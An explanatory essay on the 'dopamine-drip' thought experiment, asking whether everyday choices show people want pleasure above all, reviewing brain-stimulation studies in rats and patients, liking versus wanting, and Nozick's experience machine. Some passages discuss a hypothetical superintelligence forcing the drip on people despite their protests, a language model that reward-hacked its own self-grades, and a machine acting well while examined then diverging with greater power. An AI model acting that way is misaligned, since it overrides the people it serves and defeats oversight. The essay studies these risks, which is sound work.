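# The dopamine-drip scenario: does everyday behaviour show that people secretly want pleasure above all?

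## The dopamine-drip scenario and the argument from behaviour

The dopamine-drip scenario is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence and human values. A very powerful machine is told to maximise human pleasure, so it connects everyone to a permanent supply of a drug that keeps them in the greatest pleasure, whatever happens around them. Writers on AI mostly use the scenario to warn that a goal that sounds kind in one short sentence may lead to an outcome almost nobody wants. The scenario also raises a much older question, whether people in the end want anything besides pleasure.

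The usual wording comes from Gary Marcus, a psychologist who writes about AI. In "Moral Machines", a 2012 article for the New Yorker, Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Marcus added that almost any easy solution ends like the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, with a genie that has given people "what we've asked for, rather than what we truly desire". Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, described a similar scenario in MIRI's Intelligence Explosion FAQ, first published in 2011. In it, a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, has the goal of maximising human happiness. Rewiring human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars is easier for it than maintaining a world that suits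 brains as they are now. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes both passages to attack them.

Marcus's machine gives people a drug but otherwise leaves them as they are, while Muehlhauser's changes their brains first. The contentment of the people in Muehlhauser's jar therefore reveals little about their original brains. In both stories, dopamine is best taken as shorthand for whatever produces the greatest pleasure. Whether dopamine itself would do that is a separate question.

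Most people dislike the idea as soon as they hear it. But in the discussion under *Why No Wireheading?*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer muflax (2011), one participant reported knowing some people who would take such bliss in an instant and others who would refuse. Muflax asked the harder question of whether those who refuse could be wrong about what they want.

### Reward, pleasure and preference

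In brain research and machine learning, reward is the signal that strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers anything nice that follows good work. When a rat presses a lever and gets food, a signal follows in its brain, and the rat presses the lever more often. For a learning program the signal is just a number. The definition doesn't require anyone to feel anything. Pleasure is a feeling, and in people it accompanies reward so often that many writers treat the two as one thing (muflax, for instance, uses "reward" for any enjoyable feeling). Brain researchers also separate liking, which is felt pleasure, from wanting, which is the pull towards a thing, and find that one can occur without the other.

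A brain or a program that learns from reward also makes predictions about it. The prediction attached to a situation is its value estimate, which textbooks on reinforcement learning call the "value function". *Valence series Appendix A*, an essay on how brains might compute such things, uses a massage as its example. Before the massage the brain holds some estimate of how good it will be. During ten seconds of massage a learning process moves the estimate towards the value that the brain is registering at that moment. In the simplest version of the mathematics,

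new estimate = old estimate + a × (signal received − old estimate),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the massage turns out to be worth 8, and *a* is a quarter. The estimate rises to 3.5 after the first massage and to about 4.6 after the second. (In full reinforcement learning the estimate also takes in reward expected further off.) The estimate is there before the pleasure, it guides the decision to book a massage, and it can be badly wrong.

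A learned value function is different, despite the similar name, because it belongs to an observer. A friend who has watched someone order in restaurants for a year could write a rule that scores dishes by how much that person values them, then use it to order on the person's behalf. Researchers have tried to get computer programs to do the same through inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from someone's behaviour what they are trying to achieve.

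A person's stated preference is what they say they want or would choose, while their revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from their actual choices. A man who tells his doctor he would rather walk to work, but drives every day, even when it's sunny, has a stated preference for walking and a revealed preference for driving.

"Wireheading" means getting reward by acting directly on the mechanism that produces or measures it. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which a rat could press a bar to send current down a wire into the reward centre of its own brain. Writers now apply it to both people and machines. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, define the human kind very broadly, including new chemicals, direct electrical stimulation and the "reward hacking" that goes on in games and social networks.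 For machines, Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, discusses an imagined device called the delusion box, which lets a learning program raise the reward it observes without changing anything else. Hibbard regards this as a precise analogy to the rat, but only for programs that have a reward signal. In a real case of machine wireheading, Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained a small language model using its grades for its own news summaries as the reward. The reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. From here on, "wireheading" means the human kind unless otherwise stated.

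### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument that people are wrong about the drip starts from their everyday behaviour. They eat what tastes good, seek out company they enjoy and put off the dentist until something hurts. An observer who knew only this behaviour, and not what people say about themselves, might well conclude that they are after pleasure and that a device supplying it without limit would be ideal for them.

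Parts of this reasoning appear in forum discussions from 2011. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser argued against the claims that the desire for pleasure motivates all human action and that programming a superintelligence to maximise pleasure would make it safe. He held that people want other things as well, but at least one reader objected that people merely *claim* to want them. A week later, muflax asked how anyone can tell a real value from confabulation, a sincere but invented account of one's own behaviour. Muflax described choosing actions by predicting which ones will bring enjoyable feelings, trying them, and dropping the ones that disappoint. If muflax wanted something and getting it brought no such feeling, muflax would put that down to a bad prediction rather than to having valued the thing for its own sake.

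In the exchange that followed, muflax openly sided with revealed preferences and cited heroin and two popular computer games as evidence that plenty of people choose crude versions of the drip. The other party answered that many people will play Tetris but won't use heroin, and that some people sacrifice their lives for others. Muflax then conceded that each such product attracts only a minority, but insisted that the minorities add up and are growing.

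None of these texts contains the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. A 2015 essay by Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, comes close to the subject but does not contain the whole argument either.

1. **Ordinary choices follow pleasure.** A woman at a restaurant orders the dish she expects to enjoy most, and next time she skips the one that let her down.
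2. **Where choices and statements conflict, choices show the real preference.** A man says he would love to spend his evenings reading Tolstoy. He spends them watching short videos, so it is the videos he prefers.
3. **What ordinary choices show carries over to new situations.** Someone who loves peaches and apricots has never seen a nectarine, and her friends buy her some with confidence.
4. **The drip gives the most pleasure.** A painkiller or a glass of wine already changes how a person feels while leaving their circumstances alone, and the drip would do this completely and for good.

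*Conclusion:* people prefer the drip to any other life open to them, and their stated dislike of it is a mistake.

Let *x* and *y* be any two situations that people already know, *p(x)* the pleasure that *x* gives, and *d* the drip. By premise 1, people pick *x* over *y* whenever *p(x)* is greater than *p(y)*. By premise 2, these choices show what they prefer. By premise 3, people also rank unfamiliar situations, including *d*, by *p*. By premise 4, *p(d)* is greater than *p(x)* for every *x*. So *d* comes first in people's own ranking. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

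Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. For premise 1, the obvious evidence is a comparison of what people choose with how much they enjoy it, or expect to. Clinical cases are also relevant. Edge's *Caring Machines* describes Elliott, a patient who had lost the ability to feel that he wanted something and who got stuck over what to eat for lunch or which colour of pen to use. The essay likens him to people with severe depression who stay in bed for days because they expect no enjoyment from anything. These cases are good evidence that feeling plays a part in choosing. They are much weaker evidence for premise 1, because people could need feeling in order to choose without pleasure being what they choose for.

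Premise 1 describes a pattern in people's choices and leaves their motives open. It is easily confused with psychological hedonism, the claim that every person ultimately desires only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. The premise has to hold with very few exceptions, and soldiers who throw themselves on grenades look like exceptions. A defender can reply that these soldiers would have found survival more painful. But if any choice counts as following pleasure, the premise rules nothing out and doesn't help predict what someone would choose about the drip.

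Premise 2 depends on cases where people act against what they say they want, especially those where they take trouble to stop themselves from doing what they keep choosing to do. The standard example is smokers who pay for help to quit. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Steinhardt thinks that people are often wrong about their own values, so a program that learned values from their descriptions would pick up systematic errors. This is a reason to distrust people's stated dislike of the drip. But Steinhardt thinks actions are no safer a guide, because people often behave immorally, their values change over time, and what they do now doesn't match their long-term ideals. If that is right, premise 2 replaces one flawed source of evidence with another.

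Premise 3 depends on whether a rule fitted to ordinary choices still predicts choices when circumstances change a lot. In machine learning, such predictions can fail even when the change looks small. Steinhardt cites a program that identified names in text with 92% accuracy on one collection but only 58% on another that looked much the same. Going from peaches to nectarines is a small change, but the drip takes away work, other people and all of a person's plans at once, and no ordinary choice has ever involved giving up all of those together.

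Premise 4 seems true by definition, because the scenario stipulates a drug that gives the greatest pleasure. Whether any drug or current could do so is a question for brain research. In a longer version of the 2014 paper, published the same year by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Loosemore remarks in passing that the story presumes a continuous flood of dopamine would produce lasting happiness. A defender can reply that the drug's effect is stipulated, but then the drip is something nobody has ever experienced, and the argument depends even more on premise 3.

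Premise 2 also fits awkwardly with the conclusion. Nobody has yet had the chance to choose or refuse the drip, so people have only made statements about it. If someone offered it and most people refused, then by premise 2 their choice would show that they really preferred to stay off the drip. To save the conclusion, a defender would have to say that people refused because they failed to foresee how good the drip would be.

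Sometimes that kind of explanation is right. In a comment on *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, a forum post whose title gives its thesis, a reader describes not wanting to try sushi, giving in to a friend, and eating it all the time afterwards. It is natural to say that the reader had been mistaken about sushi. The sequence of events looks identical with wireheading in place of sushi, but the reader finds something different in calling the first refusal a mistake, and thinks the difference has to do with values. The comment also describes a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef and then likes it too much to stop. Few would say that this person had secretly wanted beef all along.

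The post itself raises a further difficulty for anyone who relies on what people would say once they were on the drip. Someone could also alter a brain so that its owner opposed wireheading, and the owner would then give the opposite testimony. One way to choose between the two testimonies is to ask whether the person consents to the alteration now. The post warns of pitfalls with this approach too, and asking for present consent brings back the stated preference that premise 2 was meant to overrule.

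### Would a clever machine make this mistake?

So far this section has used the machine only as an illustration, but most of the published argument about the scenario is about whether a machine could behave like that at all. Loosemore thought the story incoherent because it requires a machine that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet believes that kindness to humanity might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. If a person proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring them to enjoy life in a bottle, listeners would doubt that person's sanity. Loosemore could not see why the same proposal from a machine should count as a sign of superintelligence.

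Loosemore traced the error to the storytellers' unnoticed assumption that once the machine has reached a conclusion, it never asks whether its reasoning went wrong. Loosemore named this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and argued that a truly intelligent machine would know that abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that new information can overturn old knowledge, and that limited computing time forces it to cut its searches short. When its programmers protested about the drip, it would therefore have every reason to suspect a fault in its own thinking. Loosemore also recommended designs in which many weak constraints jointly settle a decision, as in neural networks, so that no single line of code about "happiness" could control the system. Loosemore observed that human beings, then numbering about seven billion, were already intelligences of this type.

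Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had already written against this sort of confidence in 2011, and Loosemore quotes him at length. Yudkowsky thought people imagine a ghost in the machine, a sensible agent who reads the code and corrects anything the programmer obviously didn't mean, but that no such agent exists apart from the code. He thought it an extremely good idea for programmers to add a routine that checks the machine's plans against their intentions, but they could get that routine wrong too. A machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore finds this odd, since he sees no reason why a machine that has to ask first would rewire anybody before asking. In the longer version for IEET, he adds that designers could simply put efficiency far down the machine's list of priorities.

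Critics of the paper replied that a machine can understand what people mean and still not be moved by it, just as a tax lawyer can know exactly what the legislature intended and use the loophole anyway. A machine whose goal is a certain state of the human brain could recognise that its programmers meant something else, and even predict that they would bitterly regret their wording, and still have no reason to stop. This reply doesn't depend on the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The machine may be uncertain about all of its beliefs, but evidence doesn't correct a goal in the way it corrects a belief. Steinhardt makes this point about learning systems in general: a program with false beliefs will notice that its predictions fail, but it might never get feedback that it has learned the wrong values. The critics seem to be right on this issue, at least for machines whose makers fix their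 goals separately from their knowledge.

Another of Loosemore's arguments is clearer in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* than in the paper. In this 2015 essay, which grew out of long exchanges with Loosemore, the AI-safety writer Kaj Sotala asks the reader to imagine training a machine on harder and harder requests. The machine learns to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights, write a sonnet, and explain why "a spring day" would spoil the metre of a line. Each request takes more knowledge of what the speaker has in mind than the one before. A machine that responded to "make people happy" by putting them on a dopamine drip would be ignoring an enormous amount of this knowledge, so it would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when told to stack blocks.

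Sotala accepted this and agreed that many of the standard thought experiments are highly unrealistic. Sotala also came to think that machines might pick up human concepts more easily than people at MIRI, Sotala included, had once supposed, because a program that learns even a simple language task learns a good deal about the world as a side effect. Language models have since borne this out. Current models routinely handle vague requests in context, and any of them can explain why a drip is not what people mean by a happy life. When GPT-4 showed in 2023 that it understood human values rather well, some researchers argued that MIRI's writers should become more optimistic. Others replied with a version of the tax lawyer argument, that knowing what people value was never supposed to be the hard part. The models have largely settled the dispute about understanding in Loosemore's favour, but the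 dispute about motivation remains open.

Sotala still worried that a machine might learn human-like values, show them reliably while people are examining it, and later, with far greater abilities, extend them to new cases in a way that most people would reject. Sotala calls this the Degrees of Freedom Thesis. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the opposite thesis, that a machine will very likely end up with human values if people teach it thoroughly, through real interaction, as it grows from below human level to human level.

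Sotala offers several reasons for doubting Goertzel. People may rely on an inner source of information, such as empathy, that a machine lacks. Sotala once talked with a person high on the psychopathy spectrum who was socially successful, even charming, but had believed until late in life that crying was a deliberate trick for getting sympathy. This suggests that someone can behave correctly with a completely mistaken theory of other people. Many humans may also behave decently only because others hold them to account, in which case a machine that learned from their example might stop behaving decently once it had power. Values may also come from bodily needs. For example, people who like meat resist the case for animal rights, and a machine that never eats would feel no such resistance. Sotala regards none of these reasons as decisive. They support the weak claim that human values are harder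 to learn correctly than most other concepts, and Sotala's estimate of the danger had fallen by the time of writing.

### If the machine has read people correctly

Everyone in this dispute assumes that people don't want the drip. Marcus's genie gives people something they do not truly desire, and Loosemore objects that the machine acts against their will. They disagree about whether a machine would fail to notice this, or would notice and carry on. Someone who accepts the argument from behaviour needs neither explanation, because on that view the machine has correctly inferred what people prefer from what they do, and provided it. The drip is then what people truly desire, even though they haven't asked for it.

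Loosemore's main safeguard is a checking routine that compares the machine's plan with what the programmers say they intended. If premise 2 is true, what they say is weaker evidence of what they want than what they do, and a machine that gave way to their protests would deny people what they most want. A machine that learned only from behaviour could make the opposite error. If premise 2 or premise 3 is false, it could wrongly conclude from an accurate record of millions of ordinary choices that people want the drip, and nothing in the record would reveal the mistake. This is a pure case of Sotala's worry about generalisation. If the argument from behaviour is right, however, the people who recoil from the drip are generalising their own values wrongly.

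The argument from behaviour gives less support to Muehlhauser's jar scenario. Ordinary behaviour can only be evidence about the brains that produce it. If people already prefer the drip to everything else, there is no need to rewire them. If they don't, their contentment after the rewiring can't show that they preferred it before.

Even if the argument from behaviour were sound, part of Loosemore's complaint would stand. The argument would show only what people prefer, and others might still have no right to impose it on them. A woman who would be happier out of her job can still reasonably object if a colleague hands in her resignation for her.

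## Brain stimulation: animals and patients who could press the button

Since the 1950s, rats, mice and a handful of people have been able to send current into the reward circuits of their own brains. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to building the dopamine drip. An animal that presses a lever thousands of times a day appears to have chosen pleasure over everything else, which would strongly support premise 1. The experiments also bear on premise 4, because some of the subjects were patients who could say how the stimulation felt.

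### Rats at the lever

James Olds, then at McGill University, made the discovery by accident. He wanted to stimulate a part of the brain that controls sleep, but one electrode landed elsewhere, and the rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received the current. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces his 1956 account. A rat that had gone 24 hours without food entered a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends. It stopped halfway along one arm, where the current came on, and never went on to the food. Another rat pressed a lever for current about once every five seconds. When Olds cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

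Olds and Milner (1954) cautiously titled their paper *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Reinforcement means only that the behaviour becomes more frequent. Others were less careful. Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, recalls that the first press report announced a "pleasure area" in the brain, and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, still credits the two men with bringing "pleasure into the brain".

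Rats clearly will press a pedal to stimulate their own brains. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews later experiments in which a rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current to the brain, the rate rose to at least 200 presses an hour, and to 7,000 at the best sites. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

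Olds worried that a small box might induce a compulsion to press, so he made rats run a maze for the current. Their first run of the day, before they had felt any current that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, rats crossing a grid that shocked their feet put up with far more pain for the current than rats that had not eaten for a day would bear for food. But much depended on where the electrodes were. Some rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to reach a point where they had had enough, pressing 1,000 times a day whether they had one hour or all 24.

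The most famous finding is that rats will starve themselves to keep pressing a lever for brain stimulation. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats one session a day in which they could press for food, and some spent it pressing for stimulation instead. This happened only when the stimulation was intense and at the right site, and when food was available only briefly. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested 16 rats that had half an hour a day to get all their water, and later all their food, with a stimulation lever on the opposite wall. Eight almost totally neglected both food and water, while the other eight ate and drank at a steady rate. Of the eight that neglected them, seven had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, which carries nerve fibres through the hypothalamus,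 and the eighth had one where those fibres converge. None of the rats that kept eating and drinking had an electrode in the bundle.

Rossi and Stutz then gave the rats the same current without making them press for it, which is closer to the drip. They had recorded each rat's presses on tape, and they played the pattern back into its brain while only the food or water lever worked. The rats ate and drank about as much as before, so they had earlier gone without because they were busy pressing, not because the current had taken away their hunger or thirst.

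A longer experiment points the same way. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015), rats received current in the medial forebrain bundle without a break for up to six weeks. They lost some weight at first, levelled off within one to three weeks, and then gained weight with the current still running. This is the nearest animal case to a permanent drip, and the animals got on with their lives. (High-frequency current of this clinical kind may not excite the fibres as a rewarding pulse does, so nobody can infer from the rats' weight that they were in bliss.)

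Work that Shizgal describes provides better evidence for the defender. If experimenters choose the site and current to avoid unpleasant side effects, a rat will press one lever to start a long train of stimulation and leave alone a second lever that would stop it. If the experimenter interrupts the train, the rat rushes over to restart it. Rats on this small-scale drip do seem to want to stay on it. Yet they don't treat the current as a necessity. When each burst requires more presses, they take fewer bursts, whereas rats that have to earn all their food work harder when it takes more work to get, and eat nearly as much as before.

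### What the patients said

The human evidence comes from very few people. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients in 1950. In 1963 he described two men who could press buttons to stimulate different places in their brains. One, who had narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button for the septal region, the area named in Olds and Milner's title. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one, and his frantic attempts sometimes left him frustrated. The other, who had epilepsy, also found some buttons pleasant, but the one he pressed most gave him the irritating feeling of being just about to remember something.

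Heath's best-known patient, a young man known as B-19, pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session in the early 1970s. Heath reported overwhelming euphoria and wrote that the staff had to disconnect B-19 despite his vigorous protests. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge later reviewed the published descriptions and found reports of sexual arousal and a strong desire to press again, but no clear statement from B-19 that the sensation itself was very pleasurable.

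Heath's work is poor evidence, and some of it was an abuse of the patients. He and a colleague stimulated B-19, a homosexual man, as part of an attempt to make him heterosexual, and they brought a prostitute to the laboratory to complete it. Many of his other patients were severely ill and could hardly refuse. Heath had no proper comparison groups, and the evidence for what the patients felt is mostly his own account. Alan Baumeister, who reviewed the Tulane programme in 2000, concluded that it had no scientific or clinical justification.

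In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues published a more careful account of a single patient. Surgeons had placed an electrode in the thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also gave her erotic sensations. Eventually she stimulated herself all day. She stopped washing, neglected her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the stimulator from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

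An observer who looked only at her use of the dial would conclude that she preferred stimulation to anything else in her life. Under premise 2, the observer should disregard her begging, even though begging is also behaviour. Her case is the best human evidence that direct stimulation can produce real pleasure and a compulsion together. In Heath's epileptic patient the two did not occur together, since the button he pressed most was one that annoyed him.

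### How researchers separated liking from wanting

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson built a research programme around that kind of oddity. They first needed a measure of pleasure that didn't involve the animal choosing or working for anything, so they used its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

Next the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats lost their desire for food, stopped eating, and would have starved without a feeding tube. But they still took pleasure in its taste, licking their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths.

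Raising dopamine had the reverse effect. Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the rat brain. As *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) recounts, the rats then put much more effort into responding to a cue they associated with food, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment of the sugar. A dose of an opioid in certain tiny areas of the brain did increase the lip-licking. *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*, a 2026 review, still attributes wanting to dopamine and liking to the brain's own opioids.

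According to *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when the current came on also pressed the lever at a high rate to stimulate itself. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used this overlap to test whether the current made rats eat by making food more delicious, which should have shown in the rats' faces. The rats ate more, but their reactions to sugar were no more positive than before, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

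A rat's facial expressions are evidence of how much it enjoys a taste, but there is no such sign of how much it enjoys brain stimulation. Shizgal, who doubts that pressing proves pleasure, admits that nobody can be sure how the rat feels at the time.

People, unlike animals, can rate what they are given. Shizgal cites a 1991 experiment in which heroin addicts worked for injections of morphine. They worked hard for low doses even though they rated them at zero, both for liking and for how much money they would pay. They also rated salt water at zero, but they didn't work for it. At higher doses the ratings rose and matched the effort. Shizgal proposes that the brain has a signal that means roughly "carry on with this", and that people feel it as pleasure only when it is strong enough or when they attend to it. Berridge interprets the result as wanting without liking. On either interpretation,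 people worked for something while reporting no pleasure from it, so effort alone doesn't measure pleasure.

### What dopamine signals

Even if dopamine isn't pleasure, it still matters when a rat presses a lever. The update rule for value estimates changes the old estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, the gap between the reward that arrived and the reward the brain expected. Short bursts of dopamine behave very much like this error. They come when a reward is a surprise, fade as the animal learns to expect it, and move to the first cue that predicts it. If an expected reward fails to arrive, dopamine dips.

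If an animal starts with no expectations and corrects its estimate by a quarter of the error at each meal, its estimate for food worth 8 reaches about 7.5 after ten meals, and the error nearly vanishes. If a laser or a drug instead directly produces an error of 8 every time, whatever the animal expects, each delivery adds 2, so the estimate is 20 after ten deliveries and still rising. According to a leading theory of addiction, which rests on this difference, the brain keeps receiving a "better than expected" signal about something that is no better than last time.

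Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*. They engineered mice so that light would activate their dopamine neurons and a sensor would glow when dopamine reached the nucleus accumbens. One lever delivered a drop of fatty liquid, and the other a short burst of light in the brain. As the mice learned, the fat itself stopped triggering a dopamine response, and its cue began to trigger one instead. The cue for the light also came to trigger a dopamine response, but the light itself continued to trigger dopamine release.

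But my arithmetic of runaway growth is too simple, because the average response to the cue for the fat was nearly twice as large as the response to the cue for the short burst of light. Dopamine also dipped when an expected burst didn't come, so the mice had formed a definite expectation of it.

When both levers were available, 27 of 68 mice preferred the fat, 13 preferred the light and 28 had no clear preference. The mice that preferred the light got no more dopamine from it than the others did. The mice chose according to what they had learned to expect. Each mouse's preference correlated with the difference between its responses to the two cues, at about 0.55, but had no reliable relation to dopamine after delivery.

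A simple prediction-error account doesn't explain why dopamine also rises steadily as an animal runs towards a reward it fully expects. Recent modelling explains the rise by adding a second system, which works out values from a map of the surroundings and uses them to train the slower, stored estimates. On this view, dopamine is still a teaching signal.

Why would a brain have liking at all, if wanting guides behaviour? Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, starts from the fact that the gut takes a long time to discover what a meal was worth. By then the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to tell which of them deserves the credit. A sweet taste provides an immediate guess. In Dayan's model the prediction error becomes

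error = *r* + [*φ*(next) − *φ*(now)] + *V*(next) − *V*(now),

where *r* is the true reward, *V* is the value estimate and *φ* is the guess that the taste supplies. Liking corresponds to the change in *φ*. Suppose a mouthful is very sweet but has no nutrients. *φ* jumps from 0 to 2 at the first taste, which makes the food seem excellent, and returns to 0 when the gut finds nothing, which takes the credit back. The two changes cancel. In Dayan's simulation such a food becomes attractive very quickly and ends up with a value of zero, while a nutritious food with no sweetness becomes attractive slowly and stays so. Dayan compares liking to a loan that wanting has to repay.

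This would explain why the two usually agree and sometimes don't. But it is a model of eating, and Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared those foods. An older result also seems to count against it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) reports that rats that can pump food straight into their stomachs do little work for it, and in some studies none, unless they also get something to taste. If nutrition is the real reward, they should work for it even without a taste. Dayan could answer that without a taste the rats have no early guess to bridge the delay, so they learn slowly.

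### When something else is on offer

A rat alone with a lever has little else to do. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. Larger doses of cocaine didn't reverse this preference, and neither did a long history of taking it. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug (heroin or methamphetamine) and opening a door to another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose the other rat, even those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction.

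Defenders of the older picture have some good replies. Animals discount rewards they have to wait for, and cocaine takes some seconds to reach the brain, while saccharin works on the tongue at once. Venniro's own rats went back to the drug when the company of another rat was delayed or came with a shock. The strength of the stimulation also matters. Shizgal and Kent Conover found that rats that had been working quite hard for weak stimulation gave it up as soon as sugar water was available, but chose strong stimulation every time. When Pascoli and colleagues increased the light from 2 bursts to 30 for 27 of their mice, 14 switched to it, 7 had preferred it all along, and only 6 stayed with the fat.

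Recent experience can also change the choice. In two experiments that Shizgal reports, thirsty rats preferred water to stimulation, but the preference reversed if they had just received some stimulation without working for it. (The section on a drug that imitates success discusses how a first trial changes later choices.) In *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus* (2020), rats also worked more for laser stimulation after long exposure to it.

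The choice experiments rule out the idea that animals automatically choose a drug or a current because it acts directly on the brain. They don't show that animals will always turn down a strong enough stimulus. They don't refute premise 1 either, since saccharin and company are presumably pleasures too, and a rat that chooses saccharin may just enjoy it more. The results also count slightly against Dayan's view, because the rats kept choosing saccharin even though it has no calories.

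Pascoli and colleagues reported in 2015 and 2018 that only some mice keep stimulating their dopamine neurons when doing so also brings electric shocks. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026) repeats the design, pairing every third stimulus with a foot shock for an hour a day over three days. One group of mice soon cut back and the other carried on. Before the shocks began, both groups had been willing to do about the same amount of work for a stimulus, so the persistent mice had not obviously valued it more. In the 2026 choice experiment, compulsive mice also failed to adjust their preferences when the rewards changed, so their pressing is weak evidence of how much they valued the stimulus at that moment.

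### A dopamine drip and a pleasure drip

Pressing the button therefore shows an urge created by earlier experience of the stimulation. Pleasure may have helped create that urge and may still accompany it, as it seems to have done for Portenoy's patient, but the pressing alone doesn't show whether it did. People who have never been on the drip have no such urge, and a rat's behaviour after a thousand bursts of stimulation can't show that they secretly have one.

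If Marcus's intravenous drip contains actual dopamine, premise 4 is very probably false. The drip would do almost nothing to anyone's mood, because dopamine in the blood hardly enters the brain. Hospitals use it to raise blood pressure. L-Dopa, which doctors give to people with Parkinson's disease, does enter the brain and is converted into dopamine there. Plewnia, Masini and Fisone (2024), in *Rewarding properties of L-Dopa in experimental parkinsonism*, found that mice with damaged dopamine systems came to prefer the place where they had received L-Dopa, but healthy mice did not. Pleasure-like effects can also occur without dopamine. *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs* (2006) notes that mice lacking dopamine still learn to prefer a place where they have had morphine, and that most experts thought euphoria was at least partly independent of dopamine.

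Extra dopamine activity seems to make people restless more than content. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, a 2026 review, describes impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, in patients taking drugs that imitate dopamine. These disorders also occur, though less often, in people who take the drugs for restless legs. The 2026 paper on incentive sensitization retells the case of a woman with Parkinson's disease who started electrical brain stimulation while taking L-Dopa. For the first weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Later the effect narrowed into a persistent shopping addiction. Her early euphoria is a reason not to rule out a link between dopamine and pleasure, but the treatment hardly left her satisfied. A machine that gave everyone more dopamine might leave many people badly wanting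 things.

A drip that really delivered pleasure would presumably have to act on the liking system, perhaps through its opioids. Premise 4 is then true by stipulation, but other problems remain. Rats have no preference between a longer and a shorter train of equally strong stimulation, once both have lasted long enough to reach full effect. Similarly, Shizgal mentions colonoscopies lasting between 4 and 67 minutes, which patients later judged by the worst moment and the last one, regardless of length. If remembered pleasure guides choices, and memory records the peak rather than the total, then ordinary choices don't show a preference for pleasure that goes on for ever. Also, on Dayan's account, liking depends on a *change* in *φ*, so a drug that raised *φ* and held it there would produce one burst of liking and then nothing. The drip would have to bypass that mechanism, and we have no example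 from ordinary life of what people would then choose.

The defender could drop the evidence from rats and rely on the stipulated pleasure alone. But researchers have seen choice and pleasure diverge under direct brain stimulation, and the defender has to say which counts when they do. If choice counts, a machine that followed the choices of Heath's epileptic patient would give him more irritation, because he preferred the irritating button to the pleasant ones. If pleasure counts whatever people choose, the argument no longer uses premise 2 or rests on behaviour.

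## The experience machine: what people say they would choose

Very few people have had a wire in their brain's reward circuits. For everyone else, the only direct evidence about the drip is what they say they would choose, and most say no. Anyone who thinks this answer is a mistake has to explain why so many people give it. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years about people's similar refusal to use an imaginary machine that would give them any experience they like.

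### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate someone's brain to give them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached. Customers choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While inside, they don't know they are in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after others. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and assumed his readers would refuse.

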